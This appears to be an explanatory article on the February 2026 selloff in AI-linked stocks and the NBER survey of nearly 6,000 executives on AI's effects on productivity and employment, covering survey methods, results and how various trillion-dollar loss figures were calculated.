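# The February 2026 AI stock selloff and the NBER survey of executives on AI and productivity

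## The reported link between the survey and the selloff

In February 2026, shares in the largest US technology companies fell steeply, and the selling spread to software makers, insurance brokers and other businesses that investors thought artificial intelligence (AI) might harm. The same month, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US non-profit that circulates new work by economists, released a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Most said AI had so far changed neither productivity nor employment at their firms. The news site Asia Financial reportedly named the survey as one factor in the selloff, which had taken more than $1 trillion off AI-linked technology shares by mid-month.

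Calling the survey "one factor" in the selloff can mean several different things. Judging any of them takes some knowledge of where the claim came from, what kind of document the survey is, and how news can lower a share's price.

### Where the claim and the figure come from

Asia Financial covers emerging markets, mainly in Asia and especially in China and India. A British company, Asia Financial News Group Ltd, owns and runs it. The February article does not appear in searches, so its date, author, wording and any other causes it gave for the selloff remain unconfirmed.

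Asia Financial had published doubts about AI well before 2026. *Is the AI frenzy a hallucinatory bubble?*, its newsletter from July 2025, discussed a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global, that the AI bubble was far bigger than the dot-com bubble of the 1990s. A bubble here means that share prices are higher than any future profits can justify. The newsletter treated share prices and the technology's usefulness as separate questions and spent most of its space on usefulness, remarking that companies which had deployed AI reported dismal returns. Editors with that outlook would readily connect a survey showing no productivity gain with a fall in AI shares. That is only a guess about how they came to link the two, and it is not evidence of whether traders did so too.

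The $1 trillion figure is easier to trace. Bloomberg's *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026), published on Sunday 15 February, put the loss at more than $1 trillion for the big technology companies investing the most in AI. Other outlets repeated the figure, including PYMNTS, whose *AI Worries Erase $1 Trillion From Big Tech Firms* credits Bloomberg. Asia Financial's figure matches in size and timing, so it probably has the same origin. If so, it covers Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, not AI-linked shares in general.

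This matters because a different trillion-dollar loss had already been reported. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg's *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026) reported that the software stocks in one exchange-traded fund, a basket of shares traded as one, had lost almost $1 trillion over seven days. Those were mostly different companies, and investors were selling them for a different reason.

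Wittenstein and Vlastelica describe both reasons. Some investors feared that the technology giants' spending on AI would not earn an adequate return any time soon (the spending fear). Others feared that AI would take business away from existing companies, and sold anything that looked exposed (the disruption fear). The reporters trace both fears back over several months and say that both became central concerns in the market in the first half of February. They do not mention the NBER survey.

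### What a working paper is

The survey's formal title is *Firm Data on AI*, and it is NBER working paper 34836. Researchers circulate working papers for comment before a journal has reviewed and published them. People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* refers to a March 2026 revision of the paper.

News reports often credit NBER working papers to the bureau itself. In an article of 17 February that brought the survey to a wide readership, Fortune (2026) accurately called it a study published by the bureau. But the bureau does not vouch for the findings in *Firm Data on AI*, which are those of the thirteen economists who wrote it (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), another working paper on executives and AI issued in the same series a month later,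 carries a notice on its front page that the views in it are the authors' own.

A working paper can still matter to investors. Journal publication can take years, and by then the results are old. If financial markets respond to academic research at all, they usually respond to the working paper.

### Market value, capital spending and the hyperscalers

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Reuters' *Big tech stocks lose billions as AI spending fears hit valuations* (2026) reports that Microsoft's shares fell about 17% between the start of the year and Friday 13 February, which cut its market value by roughly $613 billion to about $2.98 trillion. Those figures imply a starting value of about $3.59 trillion.

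The $613 billion "loss" is a fall in market value, not money that anyone paid out. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, including the great majority whose owners did not trade that day, so a fairly small amount of trading can change it by hundreds of billions of dollars. The loss is easy to confuse with the money companies have spent on AI, since both run to hundreds of billions and appear in the same articles.

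AI capital spending, or capex, is what companies invest in data centres, chips and related equipment. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, usually listed as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta. Meta runs its data centres mainly for its own services, while the other three rent computing power to customers on a large scale, but it builds at a similar pace. Wittenstein and Vlastelica put the four companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at more than $600 billion. Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the survey, used a figure of $650 billion in a talk on 19 February (Bloom (2026), in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*).

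Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS, whom Wittenstein and Vlastelica quote, calculated that the spending would consume almost all of the cash the hyperscalers' operations bring in, compared with a ten-year average of 40%. She added that the companies increasingly fund it by borrowing and issuing new shares. A company pays for a data centre up front, but the cost reduces its reported profits gradually, over the years it uses the data centre. The income is supposed to come later, and nobody knows how much there will be, so investors have to estimate it long before it appears in the accounts.

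### How news moves a share price

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Its price depends on how large investors expect those profits to be and how soon they expect them. The price already reflects what investors know or assume, so in principle only information that changes their expectations should move it.

Suppose a hypothetical company with 1 billion shares is building data centres. Investors see a 60% chance that the centres will earn profits worth $200 billion in today's money and a 40% chance that the profits will be worth only $50 billion. Ignoring building costs and the company's other business, the expected value is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = $140 billion, or $140 a share.

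A survey then comes out in which most of the company's potential customers report no gain from AI so far. If investors already expected this, their odds don't change and the share price stays at $140. If the result surprises them and they move to even odds, the expected value falls to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 = $125 billion. The company loses $15 billion of market value even though its buildings, customers and bank balance haven't changed.

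Delay also lowers the value of expected profits. Suppose the odds stay at 60–40 but investors decide that the profits will arrive two years later than they had thought. If they require a return of 8% a year, the $140 billion shrinks to 140 ÷ 1.08², or about $120 billion. In this example, the two-year delay lowers the value more than the drop in confidence did. Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at Ameriprise, told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors had been comfortable with the spending as long as it paid off eventually, but by February they wanted to know when it would.

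The same announcement can raise or lower a share price, depending on what investors already believe. In Axios' *Investors are falling out of love with AI* (2026), Bank of America investment strategist Elyas Galou says that technology companies' shares used to rise when they announced more AI spending, but that by February 2026 such announcements were making them fall. In the bank's poll of fund managers that month, a record 35% thought companies were spending too much. Amazon's shares, for example, fell 7% on Friday 6 February after it announced $200 billion of capital spending, according to Reuters' *Big Tech's $600 billion spending plans exacerbate investors' AI headache* (2026), while Nvidia, which sells the chips that such budgets pay for, rose 7% the same day. One day's prices can't prove a cause, but this split is what one would expect if investors believed the companies would spend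 the money but doubted the return.

A survey about productivity could bear on the selloff because hyperscalers recover their outlay by selling AI services, directly or through other firms. Business customers will go on paying for those services, and pay more, if AI lets them produce more with the same staff. If it doesn't, revenue disappoints and the data centres earn less than investors had counted on. According to a Reuters report carried by Kitco (2026) on 12 February, many investors expected AI to begin lifting profits more broadly in 2026, as companies saw productivity benefits. Bloom also makes the connection in his slides, under the heading "The Big Bet on AI Productivity", where the parties to the bet are AI firms, investors and the US government.

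High expectations are also easy to disappoint. Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, had been telling clients for months that nobody knew who AI's long-term winners would be, while investors priced almost every technology company as one of them. Fortune (2026), reporting his bank's note of 16 February, describes the selloff as a readjustment of expectations that had perhaps been too optimistic. Some of the news that set off selling that month was much less substantial than a survey of 6,000 executives. Wittenstein and Vlastelica report that shares in logistics companies tumbled after a press release from a tiny firm that used to sell karaoke machines and takes in under $2 million a quarter.

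The survey's scope and findings complicate the reported link. The karaoke company's release concerned a particular industry, whose shares traders could sell within minutes, whereas a survey of whole economies gives them no obvious shares to sell. The survey's main result also covers the previous three years, while a share price depends on the years ahead. The executives were fairly hopeful about those years. Yotzov and colleagues report that firms expect AI to raise their productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. An investor who had expected no gain could take that as good news.

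The survey's evidence that AI has changed little inside firms gives investors more reason to doubt that $600 billion of capital spending will pay off, but less reason to fear that AI is about to put software companies and insurance brokers out of business. If investors had reacted only to the survey, hyperscalers' shares should have fallen while those of software companies and insurance brokers steadied or recovered.

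### What "one factor" can mean

**The survey caused selling.** On this reading, some investors sold because of what the executives had reported, and prices would have been higher without the paper. The effect could have been small, even a hundredth of the fall. But the investors, or the programs trading for them, must have had the information before they sold, and the NBER dates the paper 16 February, the day after Bloomberg reported the $1 trillion loss. The result must also have differed from what they already assumed. In the invented company's case, this is the move from $140 to $125.

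The survey may have somewhat strengthened doubts about AI spending that investors already had for other reasons. For example, a fund manager who sold in early February might have read about the survey later in the month and decided against buying back. This weaker causal claim could hold for the weeks after publication even if the survey played no part in the earlier losses. It is also much harder to test, because the effect would be small and spread over many days, with no sharp drop to look for. Better evidence would come from investors or analysts who cited the survey when explaining their decisions.

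**Commentators cited the survey afterwards as an explanation.** Market reporters have to explain a fall on the day it happens, and they use whatever relevant news is available. A writer could have linked the survey to the selloff because both concerned AI and were in the news that month, even if no investor had acted on the survey. The two could still have a common cause, without either influencing the other. If AI had been slow to produce gains inside firms, executives would have reported little change to economists, and technology companies' revenues would have lagged behind their spending, which Wittenstein and Vlastelica say was making shareholders impatient.

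## Survey evidence: what nearly 6,000 executives reported

To find out how AI had affected firms, Yotzov and colleagues added the same questions to four existing business surveys. Central banks run the surveys in the US, the UK and Germany, and Macquarie University runs the one in Australia. Each survey has a panel of firms whose executives regularly answer questions about their business, such as how fast they expect sales to grow.

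### Four panels of firms

The US panel is the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which dates from 2014 and gets about 1,000 responses a month. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta looks up suitable executives in public and commercial records, phones them to confirm their job and company, and sends them an online questionnaire. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel works in much the same way. A team at the University of Nottingham phones randomly selected UK firms with at least ten employees.

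The Deutsche Bundesbank draws its panel from Germany's business register and accepts far smaller firms, requiring only one employee or yearly turnover above €12,500. Australia's Business Outlook Scenarios Survey is the newest of the four panels. Macquarie set it up in 2024 to reach senior financial decision makers in every region and industry.

US executives answered the AI questions in November 2025, Australians between 1 and 8 December, Germans in January 2026, and British executives over all three months. In slides from June 2026, Yotzov and colleagues count 1,100 US firms, 2,000 British, 2,700 German and 600 Australian, a total of 6,400. This is slightly more than the paper's "nearly 6,000". Rounding, or firms that skipped some questions, might explain the gap.

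Chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers make up over 90% of respondents in the UK, 87% in Australia and 70% in the US. Almost two-thirds of the UK respondents are finance directors, who know their firm's payroll and revenue well but may know less about how staff do their work.

The headline percentages depend on how the responses are weighted. The US, UK and German results weight each firm by its number of employees, so a firm with 1,000 staff counts ten times as much as one with 100. The Australian results are unweighted. Yotzov and colleagues then average the four countries' results, weighting each country by its number of responses. Based on the June counts, German firms get about 42% of the total weight and US firms about 17%, although the US has more than half of the four countries' workers. This hardly affects the results for the past three years, because US and German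 executives gave similar answers, but it matters a good deal for the results for the next three years.

### What the executives were asked

The questionnaire asked which of several technologies the business currently used, including text generation with large language models (the technology behind chatbots), creation of images and other visual content, data processing with machine learning, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. "AI" here is therefore wider than the chatbots and coding tools that investors mostly had in mind in February 2026, and a factory that used robots but no chatbots would count as a user.

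Executives reported how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected productivity and employment in their businesses over the past three years, and then what effect they expected over the next three. The questions defined productivity as "the volume of sales per employee in your business" and employment as "the number of employees in your business".

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that executives picked one of five answers instead of supplying a figure: a negative effect of more than 5%, a negative effect of less than 5%, no impact, a positive effect of less than 5%, or a positive effect of more than 5%. To calculate averages, Yotzov and colleagues counted the large effects as 7.5% up or down, the small ones as 2.5% up or down, and "no impact" as zero.

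Sales per employee is a reasonable measure of labour productivity, but it doesn't capture some benefits of AI. If AI lets an accountant finish the same work by four o'clock and go home, sales per employee doesn't change. The same is true if AI lets a firm spend less on outside lawyers, even though its profits rise.

### Results for the past three years

The table gives the main results by country. Effects are totals over three years, not yearly rates.

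| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| Executives' own AI use, hours a week | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reporting no effect on productivity so far | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Reporting no effect on employment so far | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| Average effect on productivity so far | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% | +0.29% |
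| Average effect on employment so far | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | 0.00% |
| Expected effect on productivity | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% |
| Expected effect on employment | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% |
| Implied effect on output | +1.06% | +0.50% | +0.81% | +0.96% | +0.76% |

Text generation was the most common use of AI, at 41% of firms. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which includes the 28% who never use it at work. Another 41% of executives use it for up to an hour a week, and 7% for more than five hours.

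Firms that don't use AI don't explain most of the lack of effect. While 69% of firms used AI, only 11% reported any effect on productivity, good or bad. Even if every firm reporting an effect was an AI user, those firms would make up only about 16% of users, so at least five in six users had seen no change.

Nine firms in ten report no impact, but gains at most of the remaining firms raise the average above zero. Suppose that out of 100 firms of equal size, 89 answer "no impact", nine report a small gain, one a large gain and one a small loss. Using the paper's scores, the total is 9 × 2.5 + 1 × 7.5 − 1 × 2.5 = 27.5, so the average gain is 0.275%, close to the 0.29% in the paper.

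The average also depends heavily on the scores assigned to the answers. If the small effects were about 1% and the large one 6%, the same 100 answers would give 0.14%. If they were 4% and 20%, the average would be 0.52%. An executive who suspects a gain of a few tenths of a per cent may well tick "no impact", which would hide a small gain spread over many firms. The 0.29% is best read as a small and probably positive effect.

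In the UK, reported productivity gains so far were largest among information and communications firms, which include software companies, at 0.8%. Professional and scientific firms followed at 0.5%, and construction firms reported none.

### Forecasts for the next three years

Executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, an average of about 0.46% a year (1.014^(1/3) − 1), compared with roughly 0.1% a year over the previous three. US executives expected 2.25%, or about 0.74% a year.

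Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) presented the results of *The Impact of AI on Productivity* at the San Francisco Fed in March, concluding that firms expect AI to roughly double US productivity growth. An extra 0.74 percentage points a year would double growth only if productivity would otherwise grow by about 0.74% a year, which is slow by the standards of recent decades. If it would otherwise grow by a more usual 1.5%, AI would raise the growth rate by about half, which would still be a large change for an economy.

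Even over this longer period, 60% of firms forecast no effect on productivity, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. The authors scored a large gain as 7.5%, so the 12% contribute 0.9 percentage points (0.12 × 7.5), well over half of the 1.44% average. The forecast therefore depends mainly on about one firm in eight and on the 7.5% score. If those firms gained 15% instead, the average would be about 2.3%.

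Executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that this would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028 across the four countries, which together have some 250 million workers. The estimate would be larger if each country were weighted by its workforce, since US firms expect a cut of 1.19% and German firms almost none. However, the survey covers only existing firms, and Yotzov and colleagues note that new ones may create jobs.

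The 0.8% increase in output is the sum of the expected productivity and employment effects (1.44 − 0.68 = 0.76). Executives were not asked to forecast output itself. Output would rise less than output per worker because firms would have slightly fewer workers.

Yotzov and colleagues also put the questions to about 3,000 US employees in December 2025, through a separate monthly survey of working arrangements. The employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The abstract compares this with the 0.7% cut that executives across all four countries expected, but the fairer comparison is with US executives, who expected a 1.2% cut. Employees also expected a smaller productivity gain than US executives did, 0.9% compared with 2.3%.

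Combined, the employees' answers imply a rise in output of about 1.4%, slightly more than the 1.1% implied by the US executives' answers. Both groups expect growth but disagree about whether it will take more people or fewer. Executives decide on hiring and may know of plans that their staff don't. Some of the UK firms expecting job cuts were asked a follow-up question, and they expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, which existing employees could easily miss.

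### "Over 80%" and "nine-in-ten"

Press reports have given different figures for the main finding because the figure in the paper's abstract changed between versions. In the February version, Yotzov and colleagues wrote of "over 80% of firms reporting no impact on either employment or productivity". They changed this to "nine-in-ten" in the March revision. Readers comparing the two might think that new responses had come in and that fewer firms were now reporting an impact.

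Only the summary changed between the February and March versions. In the body of both, more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. The version that Yotzov and colleagues published through the Atlanta Fed has the older wording, so both wordings are in circulation.

Neither version explains the change. "Over 80%" may be a loose description of 89%, or it may be the share of firms that saw no effect on either employment or productivity. Fewer than 10% reported an effect on employment and 11% reported one on productivity. If no firm belonged to both groups, up to 21% would have reported some effect, leaving at least 79% with none. If the groups overlapped completely, 89% would have reported none. "Over 80%" fits that range, whereas "nine-in-ten" describes each result separately. The range follows from the reported figures, but its connection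 to the change in wording is a guess.

The revision also dropped the February abstract's claim that the data were the first representative international data on firms' use of AI. The March abstract offers "new evidence" instead.

### Why the authors trust executives on these panels

Many surveys of business leaders recruit participants online and pay them, which gives people a reason to pose as executives. Yotzov and colleagues object that nobody can be sure who is answering. They cite Chandler and Paolacci (2017), who found that up to 80% of participants can be impostors when a paid online survey seeks a narrow group of people.

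The US and UK panels avoid this by not paying participants and by checking identities by phone. The authors think executives take part for reasons such as maintaining a relationship with the central bank, seeing the results, or civic duty. They also argue that executives are the right people to ask, because no forecaster or technologist knows how AI will work out in every part of the economy, while a senior manager has some idea of how it is going in their own firm.

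In a footnote to the February version, Yotzov and colleagues show how much the choice of respondents may matter. A paid internet survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025. A US Census survey, which is unpaid and usually answered by people below executive level, put the figure at around 9% in 2024. The two surveys also differ in their dates and definitions, so the choice of respondents can't explain the whole gap. Yotzov and colleagues' own US figure is 78%, much closer to McKinsey's.

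Their defence is weaker for Australia. The February version says the authors either do not pay respondents or, "in the case of Australian data", rely on checks for false answers, which implies that the Australians were paid. The Australian results also look the most different, with 79% reporting no effect on productivity, compared with 89% to 91% elsewhere. Australian firms may have gained more from AI, or the difference may arise because the Australian panel was recruited differently and not weighted. The paper offers no way to tell which. Australia accounts for only 600 of the roughly 6,000 firms, so this makes little difference to the overall result.

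Yotzov and colleagues also test their panels against outside data. Over about ten years, sales and employment growth in the US and UK panels rose and fell with official or payroll figures for the whole economy. The researchers first adjusted the survey series to have the same average and variability as the economy-wide figures, so the comparison shows that the panels track the timing of booms and slumps but can't show whether they measure their size accurately.

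Another check compares executives' forecasts with what happened at their firms a year later. The authors call the forecasts accurate and report a slope of 0.49 for sales, from about 36,000 observations. When one firm expected sales growth ten percentage points higher than another's, its actual growth was about five points higher on average. The forecasts therefore help predict growth, but optimistic firms tended to overestimate it and pessimistic firms tended to underestimate it.

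Forecasting sales is easier than estimating AI's effect on sales per employee, because a firm can look up its actual sales a year later. No firm can look up what its sales per employee would have been without AI, so neither the executives nor the authors have a record of past answers to learn from.

### What an investor could learn from the answers

The survey is good evidence that, around the turn of the year, most established businesses in four rich countries had AI and had not noticed it making them more productive. It is much weaker evidence about the hyperscalers' profits, because the executives work at firms that use AI and the published results don't cover what those firms pay for it or whether they plan to pay more. A firm can keep buying AI for years in the hope of a gain, and the seller earns revenue in the meantime. A firm can also gain a great deal from a tool that competition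 has made very cheap, which leaves the seller with little profit. Hyperscalers also have other income from AI, such as from advertising and consumers, which a survey of business productivity doesn't cover.

One result that got less attention bears on future revenue. 75% of firms expected to use AI over the next three years, up from 69% now, which would increase the number of business customers in these countries by less than 10%. For AI revenue from these customers to grow several times over, nearly all of the growth would have to come from existing customers using more AI or paying more for it. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that their adoption figures measure whether firms use AI, not how heavily they use it.

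The three-year window is another difficulty. For the US executives it began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tools on sale by the end were far more capable than those at the start. Many firms had also started using AI only recently. In the UK, where executives had answered the same questions in early 2025, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. So about one in seven of the UK firms using AI may have had it for less than a year. An answer of "no impact" from such a firm is weak evidence of what the newest tools can do.

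Between early 2025 and the turn of the year, UK executives raised the productivity gain they expected from AI over three years from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the job cut they expected from 0.8% to 1.4%. An investor who read only the results on AI's past effects would have missed that these executives were becoming more convinced it would matter.

The survey results depend on managers' judgement, which could be wrong in either direction. A finance director may not notice that staff save half an hour a day, or may credit AI with a good year that had other causes. US employees put the productivity gain so far at 0.49%, about twice the 0.24% that US executives reported. Both figures are small, but the gap suggests that estimates depend heavily on who is surveyed.

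In the UK panel's latest update, firms estimate that AI raised their productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years, up from 0.29% a year or so earlier. The technology adviser Heaton (2026) reports the new figure in *Half a per cent in three years*, citing the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November. The Bank still calls the effect modest. The rise of about 0.2 points is less than the 0.6 points a year that UK executives' forecast would require if the gains came evenly, though they may not. Scores of 2.5% and 7.5% are also too coarse for us to read much into a difference this small.

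## Market records: what fell in February 2026 and afterwards

The selloff that Asia Financial linked to the survey was a series of separate falls over about two and a half weeks. Software companies, hyperscalers, insurance brokers and trucking firms had their worst days at different times, and reporters gave different reasons for each. Most other shares held up. Struta (2026) reported that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, was flat between the start of the year and 6 February, while an index of North American software shares lost more than 20%.

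Investors had been moving money out of technology since late October, three months before the sharp falls of February. By 6 February the technology shares in the S&P 500 had fallen about 10% from their October peak, while energy, materials, industrials and consumer staples had each risen at least 10%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026).

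### From software to trucking

Microsoft and Meta reported quarterly results on Wednesday 28 January. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that Microsoft then lost $357 billion of market value in one day after growth slowed in its cloud business. Meta announced more capital spending than investors had expected, but its revenue was growing strongly and its shares rose. Investors sold when revenue didn't seem to be keeping up with spending, not simply because budgets were large.

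Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released add-ons that let Claude do office work such as reviewing contracts. Investors worried about what would come next, though Bloomberg notes that they did not yet see the legal tool itself as a game-changer. Technology companies lost $300 billion on Tuesday 3 February, by Fortune's (2026) count. Fortune also points to an earnings call at the software company Palantir, whose executives had argued that AI could now write and manage business software well enough to make many software companies irrelevant.

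Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had their largest one-day fall on record that week, according to Singh and Ahmed of Reuters. By Thursday 5 February, the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen for seven sessions in a row, including a 4.6% drop in the last one.

The software companies' results showed little harm. Bloomberg notes that ServiceNow and Salesforce, two of the largest, had neither missed their earnings forecasts nor told investors that they were losing customers to AI. In The Star's *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026), JPMorgan analyst Mark Murphy calls it an "illogical leap" to conclude from tools like Anthropic's that companies will write all their own software. Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs told Singh and Ahmed that good results might not reassure anyone, because they show that a business is sound now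 but can't rule out harm several years away.

The hyperscalers' shares also fell that week, but because of their spending plans. Alphabet and Amazon together outlined about $385 billion of possible spending for the year, according to AFP's *Asian markets extend global retreat as tech worries build* (2026). Amazon's budget was more than 50% higher than the year before, and its shares fell about 12% in the week to 6 February, as Dogra (2026) reports in *Foreign investors pull from Asian stocks as AI-driven tech rout spreads*.

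AI doesn't explain all of that week's selling. AFP also mentions figures showing the fewest US job openings since 2020 and the most January job cuts since 2009. Silver and bitcoin plunged as well. Traders told Singh and Ahmed that investors who had borrowed to buy were having to sell quickly, which pushes prices down regardless of the news. On Friday 6 February, software shares rose 2%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, passed 50,000 for the first time.

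The next Monday, 9 February, the selling reached insurance brokers. Willis Towers Watson fell 12%, its worst day since November 2008, while Arthur J. Gallagher fell 9.9% and Aon 9.3%. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*, links the falls to an app that uses ChatGPT to compare car insurance prices. The online marketplace Insurify had launched it six days earlier for people insuring their cars, whereas these brokers mostly arrange cover for businesses. Cindy Chen, an analyst at CreditSights, told S&P Global that the short-term effect on the big brokers should be fairly limited. Gallagher's shares kept falling and were down 17.9% for the week by Thursday's close.

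On Tuesday the wealth managers Charles Schwab, Raymond James and LPL each lost more than 7% after a start-up, Altruist, released an AI tool for tax planning, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026). On Wednesday the property services firms CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle fell 12% and Cushman & Wakefield fell 14%. The Edge Singapore names no particular product as the trigger, but quotes an analyst, Jade Rahmani, who thought investors were leaving businesses that charge high fees and employ a lot of people.

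On Thursday 12 February, an announcement by Algorhythm Holdings, a former karaoke company worth only $6 million, sent an index of trucking shares down 6.6% and shares in the freight broker CH Robinson down 15%, as Bloomberg's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the 'AI Scare Trade'* (2026) reports. The company had said its platform was helping customers increase freight volumes by 300% to 400% without a matching rise in staff. The news that set off selling had become less substantial as the week went on, which suggests that many investors were already looking for the next group of companies to sell.

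That Thursday was also the market's worst day of the fortnight. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% to 6,832.76, the Dow 1.3% and the Nasdaq composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, 2%. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that shares in the software company AppLovin fell 19.7% even though its profit beat analysts' forecasts. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, fell 12.3% after warning of thinner profit margins. Analysts thought the AI boom might be to blame there too, because it had made computer memory more expensive.

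Equinix, which runs data centres, rose 10.4% the same day on strong forecasts for 2026, and Walmart rose 3.8%. Even after the fall, the S&P 500 was close to the record it had set in late January. Choe also mentions growing doubts about whether companies spending heavily on AI would see enough profit and productivity to justify the spending, so investors were already asking about productivity several days before the survey came out.

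Dennis DeBusschere of 22V Research described the day as broad selling by investors who were cutting their borrowing. According to The Edge Singapore, he gave AI a large role but thought strong jobs figures might have contributed a little by making investors doubt that credit would stay cheap. A week earlier, AFP had cited weak jobs figures as a reason for selling. Both explanations are possible, but they show how easily commentators can find a cause for any fall.

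### Selling in Asia

Foreign investors sold $9.79 billion more of Asian shares than they bought in the week to 6 February, compared with about $3.9 billion in all of January. Dogra's figures cover seven markets, but nearly all the selling was in South Korea, at a net $7.48 billion, and Taiwan, at a net $3.43 billion. Foreigners also sold a little in Vietnam, but net buying in India, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines brought the total below the $10.91 billion sold in South Korea and Taiwan.

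The largest makers of chips for AI data centres are in South Korea and Taiwan, and their sales depend on the hyperscalers' budgets. Bigger budgets should help them in the short run, but investors who think the spending won't pay off may expect the hyperscalers to cut it later, which would cost chipmakers orders. Some foreign investors may also have sold just to take profits after years of gains.

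India's index of software exporters, which do IT work for foreign clients, fell 6% on 4 February, its worst day in nearly six years, according to Singh and Ahmed. Foreign investors still bought a net $897 million of Indian shares that week, because a trade deal had cut US tariffs on Indian goods from 50% to 18%.

The $9.79 billion measures trading, so it can't be compared with the trillion-dollar losses in market value. Prices in Asia also fell less than one might expect from the sales. South Korea's main index, the Kospi, fell about 5% at one point on 6 February but closed 1.4% lower. It rose 3.1% on 12 February, while US shares were falling, with Samsung Electronics and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix leading the gains.

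### Several different trillions

In the first half of February, reporters repeatedly put the loss at around $1 trillion, but they were counting different companies over different periods.

Bloomberg reported on 5 February that the software companies tracked by an iShares fund had lost almost $1 trillion in combined market value. The fund is probably the iShares software fund that BNN Bloomberg describes, which is itself worth only about $6 billion. Singh and Ahmed also arrived at a loss of about $1 trillion, but for the companies in the S&P 500 software and services index. That morning, before the index fell another 4.6%, Reuters' *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026) had put the loss at more than $800 billion.

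The following week, JPMorgan estimated that software stocks alone had lost $2 trillion, twice the earlier estimate. *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout* (Pringle, 2026) gives no start date or list of companies for JPMorgan's figure. The bank may have counted from an earlier peak, included more companies, or both.

On 13 February Axios (2026) put the four hyperscalers' combined loss at $1 trillion since their latest quarterly results. Two days later Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported that the big technology companies investing the most in AI had lost "more than $1 trillion", apparently over the previous two weeks. In the same article they put the combined loss for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at nearly $1.5 trillion.

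| Reported loss | Companies | From | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost $1 trillion | Software companies in an iShares fund | About 28 January | 4 February | Bloomberg |
| About $1 trillion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January | 5 February | Singh and Ahmed |
| $2 trillion | Software companies | Not stated | Week of 9 February | Pringle, citing JPMorgan |
| $1 trillion | Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet | Each company's latest results | 12 or 13 February | Axios |
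| More than $1 trillion | Technology companies investing most in AI | About the end of January | 13 February | Wittenstein and Vlastelica |
| Nearly $1.5 trillion | Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet | 28 January or a recent peak | 13 February | Wittenstein and Vlastelica |

The $1.5 trillion total is larger than Axios's partly because the reporters used different starting points. They measured Microsoft and Amazon from 28 January, Alphabet from a recent peak, and Meta from the top of the rally that followed its results, so part of Meta's loss was the reversal of a gain made days earlier. Axios measured each company from its results, which Amazon released on 5 February, so the Axios total excludes Amazon's losses earlier that week.

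The two Bloomberg totals may differ for a similar reason. Two weeks before 13 February was about 30 January, just after Microsoft's $357 billion fall. Without that fall, the $1.5 trillion total would be a little over $1.1 trillion, which fits "more than $1 trillion". The article doesn't explain the difference, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

The trillion-dollar losses for software companies and for hyperscalers also should not be added together, because both include Microsoft, which sells software and builds data centres. Microsoft's one-day loss in late January accounts for more than a third of Singh and Ahmed's figure. A large part of what reporters called a software rout therefore came from doubts about Microsoft's results, before Anthropic had released its new tools.

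### Spending fear and disruption fear

The two fears that reporters named most often should affect different companies. Fear about spending is a reason to sell hyperscalers, but not necessarily their suppliers, which get paid even if the data centres never make a profit. Fear of disruption is a reason to sell software firms and brokers.

By March, traders were using the term "AI scare trade" for selling on either fear. Gulf Times' *'AI scare trade' grips markets amid spending, disruption concerns* reports that 83% of S&P 500 companies were warning investors at the end of 2025 that AI was a material risk to their business, up from 12% in 2023. The rise may partly reflect caution, since companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

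Julia Wang, an investment chief at Nomura's wealth management business, told Bloomberg Television of the fears that AI will replace insurance brokers and software firms and that the hyperscalers won't earn back their spending on it, "Those two things can't be true at the same time." If AI is good enough to replace those businesses, customers will presumably pay a lot for it, and the hyperscalers should get their money back. If customers won't pay much because AI doesn't do enough for them, those businesses have little to worry about.

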